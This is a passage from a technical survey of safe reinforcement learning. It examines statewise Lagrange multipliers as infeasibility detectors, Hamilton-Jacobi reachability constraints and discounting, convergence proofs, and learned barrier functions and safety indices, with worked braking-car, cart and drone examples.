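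Capping the output also removes information. Yu and colleagues cap the multiplier at a large value, $\lambda_{\max}$, to stop the Lagrangian from diverging. This does not impair detection if the cap is above every multiplier that a feasible state needs. But if the reward were multiplied by 10 and the cap were 5, all states above 3.5 would end at the cap, whether feasible or not.

### Measuring growth instead of size

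Linear programming has a more rigorous version of the same idea. In *Infeasibility detection with primal-dual hybrid gradient for large-scale linear programming*, Applegate, Díaz and colleagues (2021) study an algorithm that alternates between updating the variables and the multipliers. They prove that if no solution satisfies the constraints, the multipliers grow in proportion to the number of steps, in a direction that yields a certificate of infeasibility.

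One example from Applegate and colleagues requires $x_0+2x_1\le2$, $3x_0+x_1\le2$ and $x_0+x_1\ge2$. Adding 0.4 times the first constraint to 0.2 times the second gives $x_0+x_1\le1.2$, which contradicts the third. These weights are a certificate of infeasibility, since anyone can use them to check the contradiction without trusting the algorithm that found them. Applegate and colleagues extract candidate certificates from the change in the multipliers at each step and from the multipliers divided by the number of steps, and they declare the problem infeasible only if a candidate passes the check.

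The growth rate would also help in the example on $[1,5]$. After 100 steps the multipliers at 3.9 and 4.01 are close, at 0.90 and 1.06, but the one at 4.01 is still rising by 0.001 per step, compared with about 0.000002 at 3.9. In the shared-action problem, the multiplier at a feasible state grows as the cube root of the number of steps, so its growth per step tends to zero. Multiplying the reward by 10 slows convergence but does not change the final growth rate.

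This test is harder to apply to a neural network. Its outputs fluctuate from one update to the next, the policy is still changing, and the learning rates usually shrink during training. A state's infeasibility also has no simple certificate, because showing it means ruling out every policy.

### What a very large multiplier does to the policy

Yu and colleagues point out that as $\lambda(s)$ goes to infinity, the policy ignores reward in that state and minimises the violation. This is sensible, because a car that can't avoid a collision should at least reduce the harm. In the example on $[1,5]$, the policy already chooses the least unsafe action once the multiplier reaches 1.

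Other problems need far larger multipliers. The earlier car, for example, is 12 m from an obstacle and approaching at 12 m/s. Its reward is minus the squared deceleration, a crash incurs a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and each step lasts 0.1 seconds. Full braking delays the crash from step 10 to step 15. With a discount factor of 0.99, this lowers the cost value only from about 0.90 to 0.86 and reduces the discounted reward by about 350. Full braking is therefore better than no braking only if the multiplier exceeds roughly 8,000. A detector with a threshold of 2 would flag the state long before the multiplier grew large enough for the policy to brake fully.

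The cost in this example is the same for a crash at 5 m/s as for one at 12 m/s, so the policy brakes only to delay the crash. A large multiplier makes the policy minimise whatever the constraint measures, so a designer who cares about impact speed has to include it in the cost.

### Harm to feasible neighbours

Yu and colleagues prove that, as the cap goes to infinity, the solution keeps feasible states safe while minimising violations elsewhere. They split the problem into feasible and infeasible parts and solve each separately, which they justify by treating the actions and multipliers in different states as independent. This independence holds if every state has its own action and no trajectory connects feasible and infeasible states, but a policy network uses the same weights in all states.

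Sharing a policy setting between states can make a feasible state unsafe. Suppose two equally common states share a setting $y$ between 0 and 1. State A is safe when $y\le0.5$. State B exceeds its limit by $2-y$, so it is infeasible, and its least unsafe setting is $y=1$. At every update, B's violation is at least 1 and A's is at most 0.5, so B's multiplier stays larger than A's and the policy settles at $y=1$. State A then remains 0.5 over its limit, and its multiplier also grows without bound. A test based on multiplier growth would therefore flag both states as infeasible, even though A could be made safe.

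A more flexible policy can reduce this conflict by treating A and B differently. But training still tries to fix states that cannot be made safe, and Ma and colleagues warn that persistently optimising infeasible starting states damages performance. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also warns that if its feasibility estimate learns too slowly, the multiplier may become so large that the policy can hardly improve its reward. Its algorithm reduces this problem by scaling down the multiplier's updates in states where the estimated probability of a future violation is high.

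### Cost values and safety values as detectors

Ma and colleagues give two reasons for preferring the multiplier to a simpler detector, which would flag any state where the cost critic's estimate of future cost exceeds the limit. First, the simpler detector needs accurate estimates, and in their episodes the estimates did not equal the limit even where the constraint appeared to bind. Second, a high estimate may mean only that the current policy is poor. In one state of the Car-Goal episode, for example, the estimated cost was over the limit but the multiplier was finite, and they argue that a better policy could make that state safe.

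The second reason is valid but incomplete. A cost critic does evaluate only the current policy, but the multiplier is updated using that critic's estimates. Adding up many estimates averages out random errors but not systematic ones. If the critic always overestimates cost by 0.1, then a state whose lowest possible cost is 0.05 below the limit will seem to violate it under every policy, and its multiplier will diverge.

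A more direct way to detect infeasible states is to estimate the lowest cost or violation that *any* policy could achieve. In the example on $[1,5]$, the lowest possible cost is $s-1$, so a state is infeasible exactly when $s-1>3$. This test does not depend on the reward, and an error of 0.1 in the estimate can misclassify only states within 0.1 of the boundary. For constraints that must hold at every step, the equivalent quantity is the optimal safety value function, which is the worst future violation under the safest policy. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses this function, rather than a multiplier, to decide in which states to maximise reward and in which to minimise violations.

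The drawback is that the learner must estimate the values of both the safest policy and the policy it will use. An estimate that follows the current policy too closely brings back the original problem. When *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* sped up the learning of its violation probability, the estimate shifted towards measuring the infeasibility of the current policy, and reward fell.

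### Heatmaps at different speeds

The 2026 work on the augmented Lagrangian by Zhang and colleagues has the most detailed pictures of trained multipliers. They plotted the multiplier as a heatmap over the agent's position, at several velocities, for feasible actor-critic and for their own method, which trains the multiplier network by regression.

In the Goal task, an agent has to reach a target while avoiding obstacles. With the new method, the multipliers around the obstacles increased with speed, as they should if a faster agent needs more room to brake. The multipliers from feasible actor-critic distinguished poorly between safe and dangerous areas, and at high speed they were high almost everywhere. Training rarely included such extreme speeds, so the new network's sensible multipliers at those speeds also suggest that it generalised well.

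In the Circle task, the agent travels counter-clockwise around a circular track and must stay within a boundary. The new method's heatmap was symmetric when the agent was stationary. When the agent was moving east, the high values shifted to the right, especially the lower right, where momentum and steering both carry the agent towards the boundary. Feasible actor-critic's heatmap did not depend on velocity in this way.

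Inside the obstacles in the Goal task, where the agent is already in violation, the new method's multipliers fell as speed increased, which does not fit the reading of multipliers as zero, finite or infinite. Zhang and colleagues explain that a faster agent leaves the obstacle sooner. If all these states are infeasible, their multipliers should all diverge, but after a finite amount of training their sizes still reflect how quickly they grew. An agent that needs 20 steps to leave has a discounted cost of about 18, compared with about 10 for one that needs 10 steps. The heatmap is therefore better read as showing how severe the expected violations are than which states are feasible.

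By default, the experiments also relaxed the limit on the cost value from zero to 0.1, so a state can count as feasible even if it leads to a single violation about 230 or more steps later.

Zhang and colleagues describe their multipliers as well calibrated, but their evidence is visual. They do not set a threshold, count false and missed alarms, or compare the heatmaps with a known feasible region. Yu and colleagues compare their learned safety value with the known feasible region of a simple system with a position, a velocity and bounded acceleration. They find a close match, but they do not test the multiplier this way.

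No published work seems to have measured a multiplier network's error rates against a known feasible region. The braking car would make this easy to test, because the formula $v^2\le2ad$ gives exactly which combinations of speed and distance are feasible. Ma and colleagues' braking experiment used a scalar multiplier, so it had no multiplier network to check.

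## Constraints built from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

A growing multiplier is an indirect sign that a state is infeasible, and it depends on the reward as well as the danger. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, finds the feasible region directly by computing the worst violation that would occur from each state under the safest policy. In 2022, Yu and colleagues introduced reachability constrained reinforcement learning, which keeps the statewise Lagrangian's multiplier function $\lambda(s)$ but applies it to the worst future violation instead of the accumulated cost.

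### The worst future violation

A rule such as "never come within 5 m of the van" does not imply a particular limit on discounted cost. Every positive limit permits some violation, and Yu and colleagues note that a suitable limit varies between tasks and takes engineering judgement to choose. A limit of zero expresses the rule correctly but leaves no slack, and the cost value is the same throughout the policy's feasible region, however close the policy comes to the edge.

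Reachability starts from a function $h(s)$ that is zero or negative when a state is allowed and positive when it is not. For the car behind the van, $h$ is 5 m minus the gap. The safety value function is the largest $h$ on the trajectory that follows:

$$v_h^{\pi}(s)=\max_{t\ge0} h(s_t),\qquad s_0=s.$$

The policy's feasible region is the set of states where $v_h^{\pi}(s)\le0$. The optimal safety value $v_h^*(s)$ is the lowest value that any policy can achieve, and it is zero or negative exactly on the largest feasible region.

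This value can be negative, unlike a sum of zeros and ones. A value of −3 means that the car always stays at least 3 m outside the forbidden distance. This slack lets dual ascent lower a multiplier that rose too far early in training. On the boundary of the largest feasible region, the best possible value is zero, so there is no slack.

The worst violation from now on is the larger of the present $h$ and the worst violation from the next state $s'$ on:

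$$v_h^{\pi}(s)=\max\{h(s),\,v_h^{\pi}(s')\}.$$

In the earlier drive, the gap was 8, 6 and 3 m and then stayed at 9 m, so $h$ was −3, −1 and 2 and then stayed at −4. Working backwards gives a safety value of −4 for the final state and 2 for each of the first three.

The optimal value obeys the same recursion, with the action chosen to minimise the next value. Yu and colleagues take this version from earlier work and extend it to any policy, because the safest policy ignores reward, like the car described earlier that brakes at full force from the start. Constraining the current policy's value instead lets the agent pursue reward inside the region.

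The same constraint can express a budget. If the state includes the remaining budget and $h$ is the negative of that amount, $v_h^{\pi}(s)\le0$ means the agent never exceeds the budget.

### A cart between two walls

Suppose a cart moves along a straight track, its position must stay between −5 and 5, and its acceleration can be at most 0.5 in either direction. Control theorists call this system a double integrator, because acceleration is integrated once to give speed and again to give position. A cart moving outward at speed $v$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2\times0.5)=v^2$ to stop, so a state at position $x$ is feasible when

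$$x+v^2\le5.$$

At speed 1 the cart must start braking by position 4, and at speed 2 by position 1. A cart at position 3 with speed 2 is still 2 units from the wall, so $h=-2$. But even at full braking it will not stop until position 7, which is 2 units past the wall, so $v_h^*=2$.

Yu and colleagues also limit the speed to 5, but this does not affect the feasible region, because a cart moving faster than $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$ cannot stop in time even if it starts at the far wall. The largest feasible region covers about 42 per cent of the states that satisfy both limits, so a violation is unavoidable from more than half of them.

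For more complex systems, the traditional method computes $v_h^*$ on a grid. With 100 grid points per dimension, the grid has 10,000 points for the cart but a trillion for a system with six state variables. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* puts the practical limit at six dimensions, which is the main reason for learning the value with a neural network instead.

### What discounting does to the boundary

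The plain recursion does not determine the value uniquely. If the cart is at rest at position 3, its next state is the same, and the recursion becomes $v=\max\{-2,v\}$. Every number from −2 upward satisfies this, so training would never correct a network's initial estimate of 5.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, proposed a discounted version to solve this problem:

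$$v(s)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\{h(s),\,v(s')\}.$$

For the resting cart, only −2 satisfies it. The update is a contraction: it multiplies the largest error in any estimate by at most $\gamma$, so repeated updates converge to a single answer. Yu and colleagues train their safety critic this way, and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) also uses a discounted operator.

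The single answer is not quite the worst violation, however. Unrolling the recursion along a fixed trajectory gives

$$v(s_0)=\max_{\tau}\Big[(1-\gamma)\sum_{t<\tau}\gamma^t h(s_t)+\gamma^{\tau}h(s_\tau)\Big].$$

The weights in the bracket add up to 1, so the discounted value is a weighted average of the values of $h$ up to some moment $\tau$ and cannot exceed the largest of them. Discounting can therefore make a state look safer than it is but not more dangerous, and it can only enlarge the region where the value is zero or negative.

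For the cart with $h=x-5$, steps of 0.1 seconds and a discount factor of 0.99, discounting moves the boundary under full braking from position 4 to about 4.07 at speed 1, and from 1 to about 1.50 at speed 2. A cart at position 1.4 with speed 2 overshoots the limit by 0.4, but its discounted value is still negative because the 2.7 seconds of safe travel before the violation outweigh it. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 moves the boundary at speed 2 back to about 1.05.

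As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the discounted value approaches the true one. *λ-Reachability* (2026), which studies safety for humanoid robots, describes raising $\gamma$ towards 1 during training. However, updates correct errors more slowly as $\gamma$ rises.

Another kind of discounting multiplies each future $h$ by $\gamma^t$ instead of averaging, so the value is $\max_t\gamma^t h(s_t)$. Since $\gamma^t$ is positive, each term keeps the sign of $h(s_t)$. The value is therefore positive exactly when the trajectory contains a violation, and the boundary does not move. The table compares the two kinds of discounting for the car behind the van.

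| Value at the first state | Earlier drive, $\gamma=0.99$ | Earlier drive, $\gamma=0.5$ | Steady gap of 9 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Averaging, as in Fisac and colleagues | 1.92 | −1.25 | −4 |
| Shrinking each future $h$ | 1.96 | 0.5 | 0 |

The last column shows the drawback of the second kind. On an infinite safe trajectory, the discounted values of $h$ approach zero, so every safe state has a value of zero, which leaves no slack to let the multipliers fall. This matters less over a finite horizon, where *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) uses the second kind, or when the agent must also reach a target. For tasks with a target, *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) proves that its discounted value has the same zero sublevel set for every discount.

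The two kinds are easy to confuse. *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) defines its safety value by shrinking each future $h$ but trains it with the averaging recursion. The two can differ on whether a state is safe, as the middle column shows.

### An objective in two parts

Yu and colleagues ask for different things inside and outside the set $S_F$ of feasible start states:

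$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_0}\Big[v^{\pi}(s)\,\mathbf 1_{s\in S_F}-v_h^{\pi}(s)\,\mathbf 1_{s\notin S_F}\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad v_h^{\pi}(s)\le0\ \text{ for every } s\in S_F.$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. From a feasible start, the policy maximises reward and must never violate the constraint. From an infeasible start, where some violation is certain, it minimises the worst violation and ignores reward.

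The learner does not know $S_F$, so it cannot compute this objective. The algorithm instead uses a surrogate Lagrangian that treats all start states alike:

$$\hat L(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_0}\big[-v^{\pi}(s)+\lambda(s)\,v_h^{\pi}(s)\big],\qquad 0\le\lambda(s)\le\lambda_{\max}.$$

The multipliers are meant to separate feasible states from infeasible ones. In a feasible state, $\lambda(s)$ settles at a value just large enough to enforce the constraint. In an infeasible state, it rises to the cap $\lambda_{\max}$, and if the cap is high enough, the reward term hardly matters. The two problems become equivalent as the cap goes to infinity, provided that the policy can treat feasible and infeasible states independently, which a network with shared weights cannot fully do.

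### Two algorithms

The off-policy algorithm, reachable actor-critic, builds on soft actor-critic. It closely resembles feasible actor-critic, but it replaces the cost critic with a safety critic $Q_h$ and doesn't require choosing a limit $d$. The policy minimises the average of $-Q(s,a)+\lambda(s)\,Q_h(s,a)$ over states from the replay buffer, and the multiplier network maximises the same expression.

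Sampling from the buffer causes less trouble here than in feasible actor-critic, where a start state could exceed its limit while every later state was within its own. This cannot happen when the safety value measures the worst violation. If the current state is allowed but its safety value is positive, the next state's value must also be positive, and so on up to the violation itself. The multiplier therefore rises at every state along the way, including the last one where braking would have helped.

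The on-policy algorithm, reachability constrained optimization, is built on PPO. It runs whole episodes, uses the largest $h$ from each state to the end of the episode as the target for the safety value, and discards the data after each round of updates. It can compute this maximum directly because episodes are finite, but it misses any violation that would occur after an episode ends.

### A convergence theorem for three speeds

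Yu and colleagues prove that their actor-critic algorithm converges with probability 1 to a locally optimal policy. The proof requires the critics to learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multipliers slowest, with the ratio of each step size to the next faster one shrinking to zero. For example, step sizes of $k^{-0.6}$, $k^{-0.8}$ and $k^{-1}$ at update $k$ would work. After a million updates, the policy's step size would be about a sixteenth of the critics', and the multipliers' about a sixteenth of the policy's.

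The separation simplifies the analysis because the policy can be treated as fixed while the critics converge to its values. For the policy updates, the critics can be treated as accurate and the multipliers as fixed, so the policy converges to a local minimum of the Lagrangian. The multipliers then change by gradient ascent, and the policy keeps adjusting to them. The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions, a bound on episode length, smooth function approximators and at least one policy that keeps every feasible start safe.

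Even with these assumptions, the proof has gaps. It shows that the critic converges to the fixed point of the discounted recursion but then treats that fixed point as the safety value, so the theory doesn't account for the shift in the boundary.

The last step is also doubtful. The proof shows that the final multipliers maximise the Lagrangian when the policy readjusts to every change in them, and then concludes that they also maximise it when the policy is held fixed. The second claim implies the first but does not follow from it, because the Lagrangian is as high or higher when the policy does not readjust. The step can be repaired if each state has its own multiplier and the best policy changes smoothly with the multipliers. It cannot be repaired where the best policy jumps, as in the peak-cost example of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, where the best policy switches between always stopping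 and always continuing, and no pair of policy and multiplier is stable.

A local optimum is also a weak guarantee of safety. Suppose a car can avoid an obstacle only by swerving widely, while a small swerve reduces the depth of the collision and a slightly larger one hits a second obstacle. Gradient descent can get stuck at the small swerve. The multiplier then rises to its cap in a state that another policy could make safe. The result that every permitted policy keeps the whole largest feasible region safe does not apply, because the small-swerve policy is not permitted.

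The proof's assumptions fail with neural networks. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their state spaces are continuous and that the smoothness of networks is an open question, and they clip gradients in place of the bounded weights the proof requires. The discounted recursion is a contraction when the critic is a table of values, but a neural network critic must also be fitted to the updated targets, and this fitting can undo the contraction.

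The three speeds are also only approximate. On the drone task below, the learning rate falls from 0.0001 to 0.000001 for the critics, from 0.00002 to 0.000001 for the policy, and from 0.0000006 to 0.0000001 for the multiplier network. The ratio of the policy's rate to the critics' therefore rises from 0.2 to 1, and the ratio of the multiplier's rate to the policy's rises from 0.03 to 0.1. Updating the policy every fourth step and the multiplier every twelfth keeps the speeds apart, but the ratios still grow during training, whereas the theorem requires them to shrink.

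### From the cart to robots with lidar

Yu and colleagues first tested the safety value on the double integrator. The learned region closely matched the one a standard numerical toolbox computed. Two controllers that plan ahead did less well, one because of discretisation errors and the other because its barrier-function constraint made the region too small. The comparison is visual and has no error measure, but it is the best check of the method's central claim because the correct boundary is known.

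*Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the error in a learned value function for a double integrator. If the learned value is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, shifting it up and down by $\varepsilon$ gives two boundaries with the true one between them. The method certifies both with an automated logic solver. The certificate covers only a bounded region of a two-dimensional system, which is much simpler than a robot with dozens of sensor readings.

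In the second test, a simulated drone had to follow a circle of radius 1 around a point at height 1 while keeping its height between 0.5 and 1.5. Two thirds of the circle lies outside this band, so the drone had to follow it less accurately to stay safe. Over five training runs, drones trained with reachable actor-critic learned to follow the circle inside the band and fly along the band's edge elsewhere, with no violations. Drones trained with a scalar multiplier on accumulated cost or with a fixed penalty followed the circle more closely but left the band. Those trained with a barrier function stayed inside by flying back and forth horizontally, and those trained with a safety index crossed the upper limit.

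The learned region also made physical sense. States near the upper limit counted as infeasible when the drone was moving up, and states near the lower limit did when it was moving down. But the test flights all began at rest, from four points where hovering would have been safe. They show that the policy stays safe from easy starts, but they don't show whether it can keep the drone safe when it starts at the edge of the region.

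The on-policy version ran on three Safety Gym tasks, in which a point robot, a car and a four-legged robot sensed obstacles with lidar. The largest task had 112 observations and 12 actions. The method had the lowest violation rate in each task, with returns comparable to or better than those of the other constrained methods.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of the multiplier function, because the constraint changed too. The scalar baselines limited accumulated cost, while the new method limited the worst violation. Testing a scalar multiplier on the average safety value, or a multiplier network on accumulated cost, would have separated the two effects.

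Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method violates constraints more often early in training, because it explores the boundary of the feasible region instead of staying well inside. They suggest learning a model of the system so that more of these violations happen in simulation.

### Planning for an uncertain model

Yu, Zou and colleagues followed up this suggestion with an algorithm that trains five networks to predict the next state and then practises on short simulated trajectories. A learned model can be wrong, and a wrong prediction can make a dangerous state look safe. Their safety critic therefore outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for the worst future violation, and the constraint applies to a cautious estimate:

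$$\mu(s,a)+k\,\sigma(s,a)\le0.$$

With $k=2$, a normally distributed violation stays below the estimate $\mu+k\sigma$ about 97.7 per cent of the time. If $\mu=-0.5$ and $\sigma=0.3$, the action passes with $k=1$, where the estimate is −0.2, but fails with $k=2$, where it is 0.1. As the model improves, $\sigma$ falls and the constraint loosens automatically. The worst case over a trajectory may not be normally distributed, and the approximation may be coarse, according to the paper.

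A second policy, called the shield, ignores reward and minimises the cautious estimate. The critic evaluates each action on the assumption that the shield takes over afterwards, so an action can satisfy the constraint even if the agent's present policy would not keep it safe. This permits a larger region, and the ablation on a car-navigation task found higher returns with about the same safety. During training, the shield replaces any action that fails the test. During evaluation, the agent mixes the two policies' actions and uses the passing mixture closest to its own choice.

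Over five runs on each of four tasks, the method had fewer violations during training than any of seven baselines, including reachable actor-critic. Its final policies were almost free of violations, though its returns were sometimes slightly lower.

Without the shield, the trained policy still violated the constraint at times, which Yu, Zou and colleagues attribute to the cap on the multiplier. Suppose the cap is 100 and an action earns 0.5 more reward by exceeding the limit by 0.001. The penalty is at most 0.1, so training still favors the action. Preventing the violation would take a multiplier of 500. The shield avoids this problem because it responds to the sign of the estimated violation, not its size, but part of the method's safety then comes from overriding the policy that was trained with the multipliers.

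### When outcomes are random

The original method assumes that each action has one definite outcome. If outcomes are random, averaging the worst violation lets safe outcomes offset unsafe ones, which is the problem reachability was meant to solve. Suppose $h$ is now −1. With probability 0.2, it reaches its maximum of 2 at the next state, violating the limit; otherwise, it never exceeds −1. The expected worst value is $0.2\times2+0.8\times(-1)=-0.4$, which satisfies the constraint despite the 20% chance of a violation.

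Control theorists often guard against the worst possible disturbance. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this by formulating the safety value as a game between the controller and an opponent who chooses the disturbances. This approach can be far too cautious when the worst disturbance is very unlikely.

*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* estimates the probability $\phi(s)$ of ever violating the constraint from state $s$. This probability satisfies an exact recursion, in which $\phi(s)$ is 1 if $s$ already violates the constraint and otherwise equals the average of $\phi$ over the next states. The learned version, $p(s)$, multiplies the next state's estimate by a discount factor to guarantee convergence.

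The method also replaces the worst violation with the accumulated cost $v_C^{\pi}$, for two reasons. First, a robot standing 2 m inside a hazard has a safety value of at least 2 whatever it does next, so the worst violation is the same whether it leaves at once or stays there forever. Its accumulated cost, however, falls with every step it spends outside. The paper proves that, for deterministic systems, minimising accumulated cost brings the agent back to the feasible region if a return is possible and the discount factor is close enough to 1. Second, the worst violation is a weak training signal because it does not reflect improvements elsewhere on the trajectory.

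The resulting Lagrangian blends the two objectives according to $p(s)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_0}\Big[\big(-v^{\pi}(s)+\lambda v_C^{\pi}(s)\big)\big(1-p(s)\big)+v_C^{\pi}(s)\,p(s)\Big].$$

As printed, $\lambda$ does not depend on the state, but the price of cost does. Dividing the weight on cost by the weight on reward gives

$$\lambda+\frac{p(s)}{1-p(s)}.$$

With $\lambda=1$, the effective multiplier is 2 where the probability of a violation is 0.5, 10 where it is 0.9, and 100 where it is 0.99. The formula behaves like a multiplier function that goes to infinity in states where a violation is unavoidable, but it uses an estimated probability, so violations don't need to accumulate over thousands of updates. Discounting weakens this effect when the violation is far in the future. With a discount factor of 0.99, a certain violation 100 steps away has $p\approx0.37$ and adds only about 0.6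 to the effective multiplier.

The experiments compared this method with reachability constrained reinforcement learning on tasks from three simulators. On the Safety Gym button task, the older method earned slightly more reward but had over three times as many violations. On other tasks, it had either high reward and high cost, as when rolling a ball, or low reward and low cost, as when driving a car to targets. Combining the new probability estimate with the old worst-violation constraint also led to high accumulated cost, which suggests that the change of constraint itself mattered.

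The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the older method, whose theory does not cover the random policies and environments in these tests. The paper also defines $h$ as zero in every allowed state, whereas Yu and colleagues let it be negative. If the baseline used the paper's definition, its safety value was never negative, so its multipliers could rise but never fall.

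## Learning a safety certificate together with the multipliers

The cost value and the safety value both depend on everything that happens after a state, so a critic has to learn them from long chains of estimates. A safety certificate is a function of the state designed so that safety can be checked by looking only one step ahead. Such a function is hard to find. In 2021, Haitong Ma and several co-workers, who had introduced multiplier networks to safe reinforcement learning with their feasible actor-critic, trained a certificate together with the policy and the multipliers.

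### How one step can stand in for the whole future

One kind of certificate is the control barrier function, $B(s)$. Yang and colleagues define it by two requirements. It must be positive in every state that violates the constraint, and in every state some action must lead to a next state $s'$ where $B$ is low enough. In its simplest form, the second requirement is

$$B(s')\le(1-\rho)\,B(s),\qquad 0<\rho\le1.$$

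If $B(s)\le0$, the right-hand side is also zero or negative, so $B(s')\le0$, and the same argument applies from $s'$ onward. A policy that meets the condition at every step therefore never leaves the region where $B\le0$, which contains no violations.

The safety index, which Liu and Tomizuka proposed in 2014, works in much the same way. For collision avoidance, a common form is

$$\phi(s)=\sigma+d_{\min}^{\,n}-d^{\,n}-k\,\dot d,$$

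where $d$ is now the distance to the obstacle, $\dot d$ its rate of change, $d_{\min}$ the smallest permitted distance, and $\sigma$, $n$ and $k$ are parameters. If $d_{\min}=0$ and $h=-d$, this becomes $\sigma-(-h)^n+k\dot h$. The condition on each step is

$$\phi(s')\le\max\{\phi(s)-\eta,\,0\}.$$

A negative index must not become positive at the next step, and a positive index must fall by at least $\eta$ per step until it reaches zero. With $\eta=0.1$, an index of 2 returns to zero within 20 steps.

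The index includes a rate of change because braking changes a car's speed before it changes its position. If the index were just $-d$, the braking force would not affect its value at the next step, so the condition could not influence the car. Because of this delay, control theorists say that distance has a relative degree of two with respect to braking.

### Good and bad parameters for a braking car

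The car in Yang and colleagues' tests can brake at up to 10 m/s², so it needs 5 m to stop from 10 m/s. They use the barrier function $B=-d+kv^2$, where $d$ is the distance to the obstacle and $v$ is the speed. Keeping $B$ from rising above zero requires a deceleration of $1/(2k)$. At $k=0.05$ this is 10 m/s², the car's limit, and the region where $B\le0$ is the largest feasible region. At $k=0.5$ the car must stay 50 m away at 10 m/s, ten times its stopping distance. At $k=0.02$ the constraint allows it to come within 2 m at that speed, but holding $B$ at zero would require braking at 25 m/s².

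A safety index can be too strict and impossible to satisfy with the same parameters. With $\phi=0.12-d^n+kv$, preventing a rise at $\phi=0$ requires a deceleration of at least $n\,d^{\,n-1}v/k$. At 10 m/s this gives:

| $n$ | $k$ | Distance at which $\phi=0$ | Deceleration needed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 7.1 m | 28 m/s² |
| 2 | 50 | 22.4 m | 8.9 m/s² |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 5.9 m | 9.0 m/s² |

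With the first pair of parameters, a car 7.1 m away could still stop in time, but its index becomes positive however hard it brakes. At 15 m/s the index is zero at 8.7 m, where a crash is certain because the car needs 11.25 m to stop. At 1 m/s the same index requires the car to stay 2.3 m away, although it can stop in 5 cm. Raising $k$ to 50 makes the condition possible to satisfy at speeds up to 10 m/s but more than triples the distance the car must keep at 10 m/s. Changing the shape of the index works much better. Yang and colleagues find that the last pair reproduces the largest feasible region, while the first lets some cars leave the region the index was meant to keep them in.

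The barrier condition also limits how quickly a car may approach the edge. Suppose $k=0.05$, $\rho=0.1$ and each step lasts 0.1 seconds. A car 10 m away at 10 m/s has $B=-5$, and its next value must be at most −4.5. To meet this limit, it must brake at about 5.1 m/s², even though it has twice the distance it needs to stop. The index condition only requires the next value to be zero or less, so the car could keep coasting. In Yang and colleagues' tests, cars under the barrier condition slowed early, while those under the index condition waited until they reached the edge.

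Neither condition is quite exact in discrete time. At 5 m and 10 m/s, the barrier function that should be perfect requires 10.6 m/s² of braking over the next 0.1-second step, slightly more than the brakes can provide. Yang and colleagues chose $\rho$ from experience and did not check that an allowed action always exists.

### A barrier condition with a known model

The group's first attempt to build such a condition into reinforcement learning assumed a model of the car and the traffic around it. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning using Generalized Control Barrier Function*, kept the distance itself as the barrier function but compared states $m$ steps apart:

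$$h(s_{t+m})\le(1-\rho)^m\,h(s_t).$$

Here $m$ is the relative degree, the number of steps before an action affects $h$. *Feasibility Enhancement of Constrained Receding Horizon Control Using Generalized Control Barrier Function* (2021) introduced this condition because a one-step version does not restrict the action when $m > 1$. If the first $m$ states are safe and the condition holds at every step, all later states are safe.

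Each policy update approximates the constrained problem by a simpler one and solves for that problem's multipliers directly, without a multiplier network. If the simpler problem has no solution, the algorithm takes a recovery step to reduce the violation. An adaptive version also loosens the condition by raising $\rho$ whenever the predicted violation exceeds a tolerance.

Loosening the condition can make it too weak. For the braking car, with $m=2$ and $\rho=0.1$, a car 8 m away at 10 m/s must still be 6.48 m away two steps later. Full braking leaves it at 6.1 m, so the car cannot meet the condition even though it can stop in time. With $\rho=0.3$, the condition allows the car to coast until it is 3.9 m away, which is too close to stop. The adaptive version can therefore make the optimisation problem solvable again by loosening the condition, without making the car any safer.

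The method nevertheless reduced violations compared with two baselines at a simulated intersection with eight surrounding vehicles. One baseline, CPO, uses no model. The other was a model-based method that imposed the original distance constraint on each of 10 predicted steps, while the new method predicted three steps.

| Method | Average violation per episode | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive barrier condition | 0.169 | −1.052 |
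| Fixed barrier condition | 0.374 | −0.769 |
| Model-based, original constraint | 0.493 | −0.785 |
| CPO | 0.646 | −0.735 |

The adaptive version had 74 per cent less violation than CPO and 66 per cent less than the model-based baseline, but also the lowest return. On average, the two barrier methods needed 3.36 times fewer interactions than the model-based baseline to reach set levels of return. Ma and colleagues ran a trained policy on a real car among virtual vehicles in nine traffic situations, where it avoided collisions by braking, waiting, accelerating or steering around them. They report that violations still occurred, and attribute them to solving each update only approximately.

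### A fixed index without a model

In November 2021 the group removed the need for a model. *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2021) starts from a problem with costs of 0 and 1. The learner receives a cost only after something dangerous happens, so once a policy is safe, it stops producing the data that taught it what to avoid. An index can rise while the agent is still outside the hazard, which gives the learner a warning without a violation.

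Their algorithm, safe set actor-critic, keeps the index fixed and trains a critic $Q_\phi(s,a)$ to predict

$$\phi(s')-\max\{\phi(s)-\eta,\,0\}.$$

The stored data include the distance and speed before and after each step, so the target can be computed without estimating later costs. Training is ordinary regression, equivalent to learning a cost value with a discount factor of zero. The policy and the multiplier network then use the feasible actor-critic updates, with $Q_\phi$ in place of the estimated excess cost.

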